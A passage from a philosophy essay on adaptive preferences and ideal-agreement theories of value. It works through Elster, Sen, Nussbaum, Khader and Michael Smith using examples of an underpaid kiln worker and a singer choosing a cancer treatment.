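Someone can fully understand her situation and still want very little, because she has never been able to have more. Such wants are *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can get. The fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, and he doesn't know that he thinks they are sour because he can't reach them.

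The economist Amartya Sen worried that poor people's contentment could hide how badly off they were. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, who were generally more deprived. These answers describe health rather than preferences, but a woman who doesn't think she is ill is unlikely to ask for a doctor.

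In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent many years carrying bricks at a kiln in southern India. She earned less than the men and could not be promoted to the better jobs open to them. She didn't protest, because she saw this as the way things were.

Suppose the owner of a kiln like this has one training place for a better job. He asks a woman in Jayamma's position whether she wants it, and she says no. Following her preference saves him some trouble. But she may have stopped wanting promotion because he refused it to women for twenty years. If so, it seems unfair for him to benefit from a preference he caused.

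If he makes her take the training against her wishes, she loses work she is used to, and a man in charge has once again decided what is good for her. He may also be wrong about why she refused. Perhaps she dislikes responsibility, as some of the men do. Everyone's circumstances shape what they want, so the fact that hers did doesn't by itself justify overriding her preference. For example, nobody thinks a man of fifty needs help because he has adapted to what is possible and no longer hopes to play professional football.

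Nussbaum's solution is a list of central capabilities that everyone should have but needn't use, such as the ability to be healthy, get an education and work on equal terms with others. The owner should therefore make training and promotion really available to the woman and let her refuse them. This respects her choice more than forcing her would, and it doesn't treat her earlier silence as proof that she had no complaint.

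Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) considers both how a person came to have a preference and how it affects her life. Khader is concerned with preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that make flourishing difficult, and that they would probably give up in better conditions. In her view, having such preferences doesn't show that someone can't think for herself. A woman who accepts low pay may have worked out that she would lose her job if she complained. Khader wants people who try to help her to discuss her reasons with her rather than assume they already understand them.

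Discussing the woman's preference with her seems better than just following or overriding it, but the owner still needs a standard of fair pay. He should pay her the same as the men for the same work now, whether or not she has asked for it and however long the discussions take. If she thinks men deserve more, he has to rely on a view of fair pay that she doesn't share yet.

### If informed people would agree

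She and the owner might both come to share it if they were fully informed, and then it wouldn't matter which of them applied the test. If all informed people would accept the same acts, the test would produce no false permissions or false prohibitions.

But then the owner would not need to imagine being underpaid himself, because any informed person's verdict would be enough. Tapper objects similarly to Singer's general standards, asking "what need is there for the rule?" once we have brought them in.

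Informed people might all accept equal pay because it is already fair, just as accurate watches agree because it is ten o'clock. But their acceptance might instead be what makes equal pay fair. In that case, fairness would depend on everyone's acceptance, not the evaluator's in particular. The owner's own reaction is only evidence of how informed people would react, and he may not be well informed.

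It is also doubtful that informed people would agree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reasons for action only if the desires of all fully rational people would converge, and he was optimistic that they would. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he calls this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to Singer and Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's arguments and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon concludes that morality depends on principles people could agree to.

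At least one of them may have started from a bad premise. But to say which, we need to know which premises are credible. We can't give the obvious explanation, that credible premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, because we were supposed to learn what is desirable from what ideal reasoners agree on. Smith now hopes to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, which is closer to Gewirth's strategy.

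Agreement among actual people wouldn't be enough for Smith's original theory. Even if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, people with different desires could have existed. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, remarks that if actual agreement were enough, we could make ourselves right by killing everyone who disagreed. He also doubts that past moral agreement is good evidence of what informed people would think, because much of it came from force, religious authority or a shared upbringing.

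### If informed people would still disagree

Firth's ideal observer faces this problem too. Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could have all the required qualities and still react differently to the same act. Firth requires the observer to be "normal" in other respects, but a normal observer could be cautious and would approve of surgery for the singer, or could be romantic and would approve of radiotherapy.

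Information can even create disagreement. The singer and her doctor agreed about the lump while they were both wrong about it. They disagreed once they had seen the right scan, because the difference in how much they valued a voice had not mattered until then.

A defender can reply that idealising is meant to remove errors, and that the differences that remain are legitimate differences of taste. Informed people can prefer different ice creams, as long as they agree that people who like chocolate should get chocolate. Smith used this idea to defend convergence. He prefers beer to wine, but agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar that sells good wine. Similarly, the man who loves parties and the neighbour who dreads them might agree, once informed, that each person's birthday should suit that person.

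That reply works for parties, but not for everything people prefer. Sobel uses Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in a case where he likes it, so his dislike is a taste. He opposes cruelty in every case, even one where he would want to be cruel, so his opposition is an ideal. For informed people to agree in the way Smith needs, they have to share ideals and agree about which preferences are ideals and which are tastes. People disagree about this even with clothes. Some treat dressing fashionably as a taste, while others want to look fashionable even in a future where they have stopped caring.

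The doctor might regard the singer's love of singing as an unusually strong taste. She can then say, "If I loved singing that much, I would want radiotherapy," and accept it for the singer even though she would choose surgery for herself. But she might hold the ideal that nobody should give up a 15-point better chance of survival to keep a voice. She would then want surgery even if she loved singing, and would think the singer ought to want it too.

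Neither of them is wrong about the cancer or the odds, so discussing the scan further would not bring them closer to agreement. Most people would say the singer should decide, because it is her life. They may well be right, but that is a view about who is entitled to choose, and a doctor who puts survival first could know everything about both treatments and still disagree.
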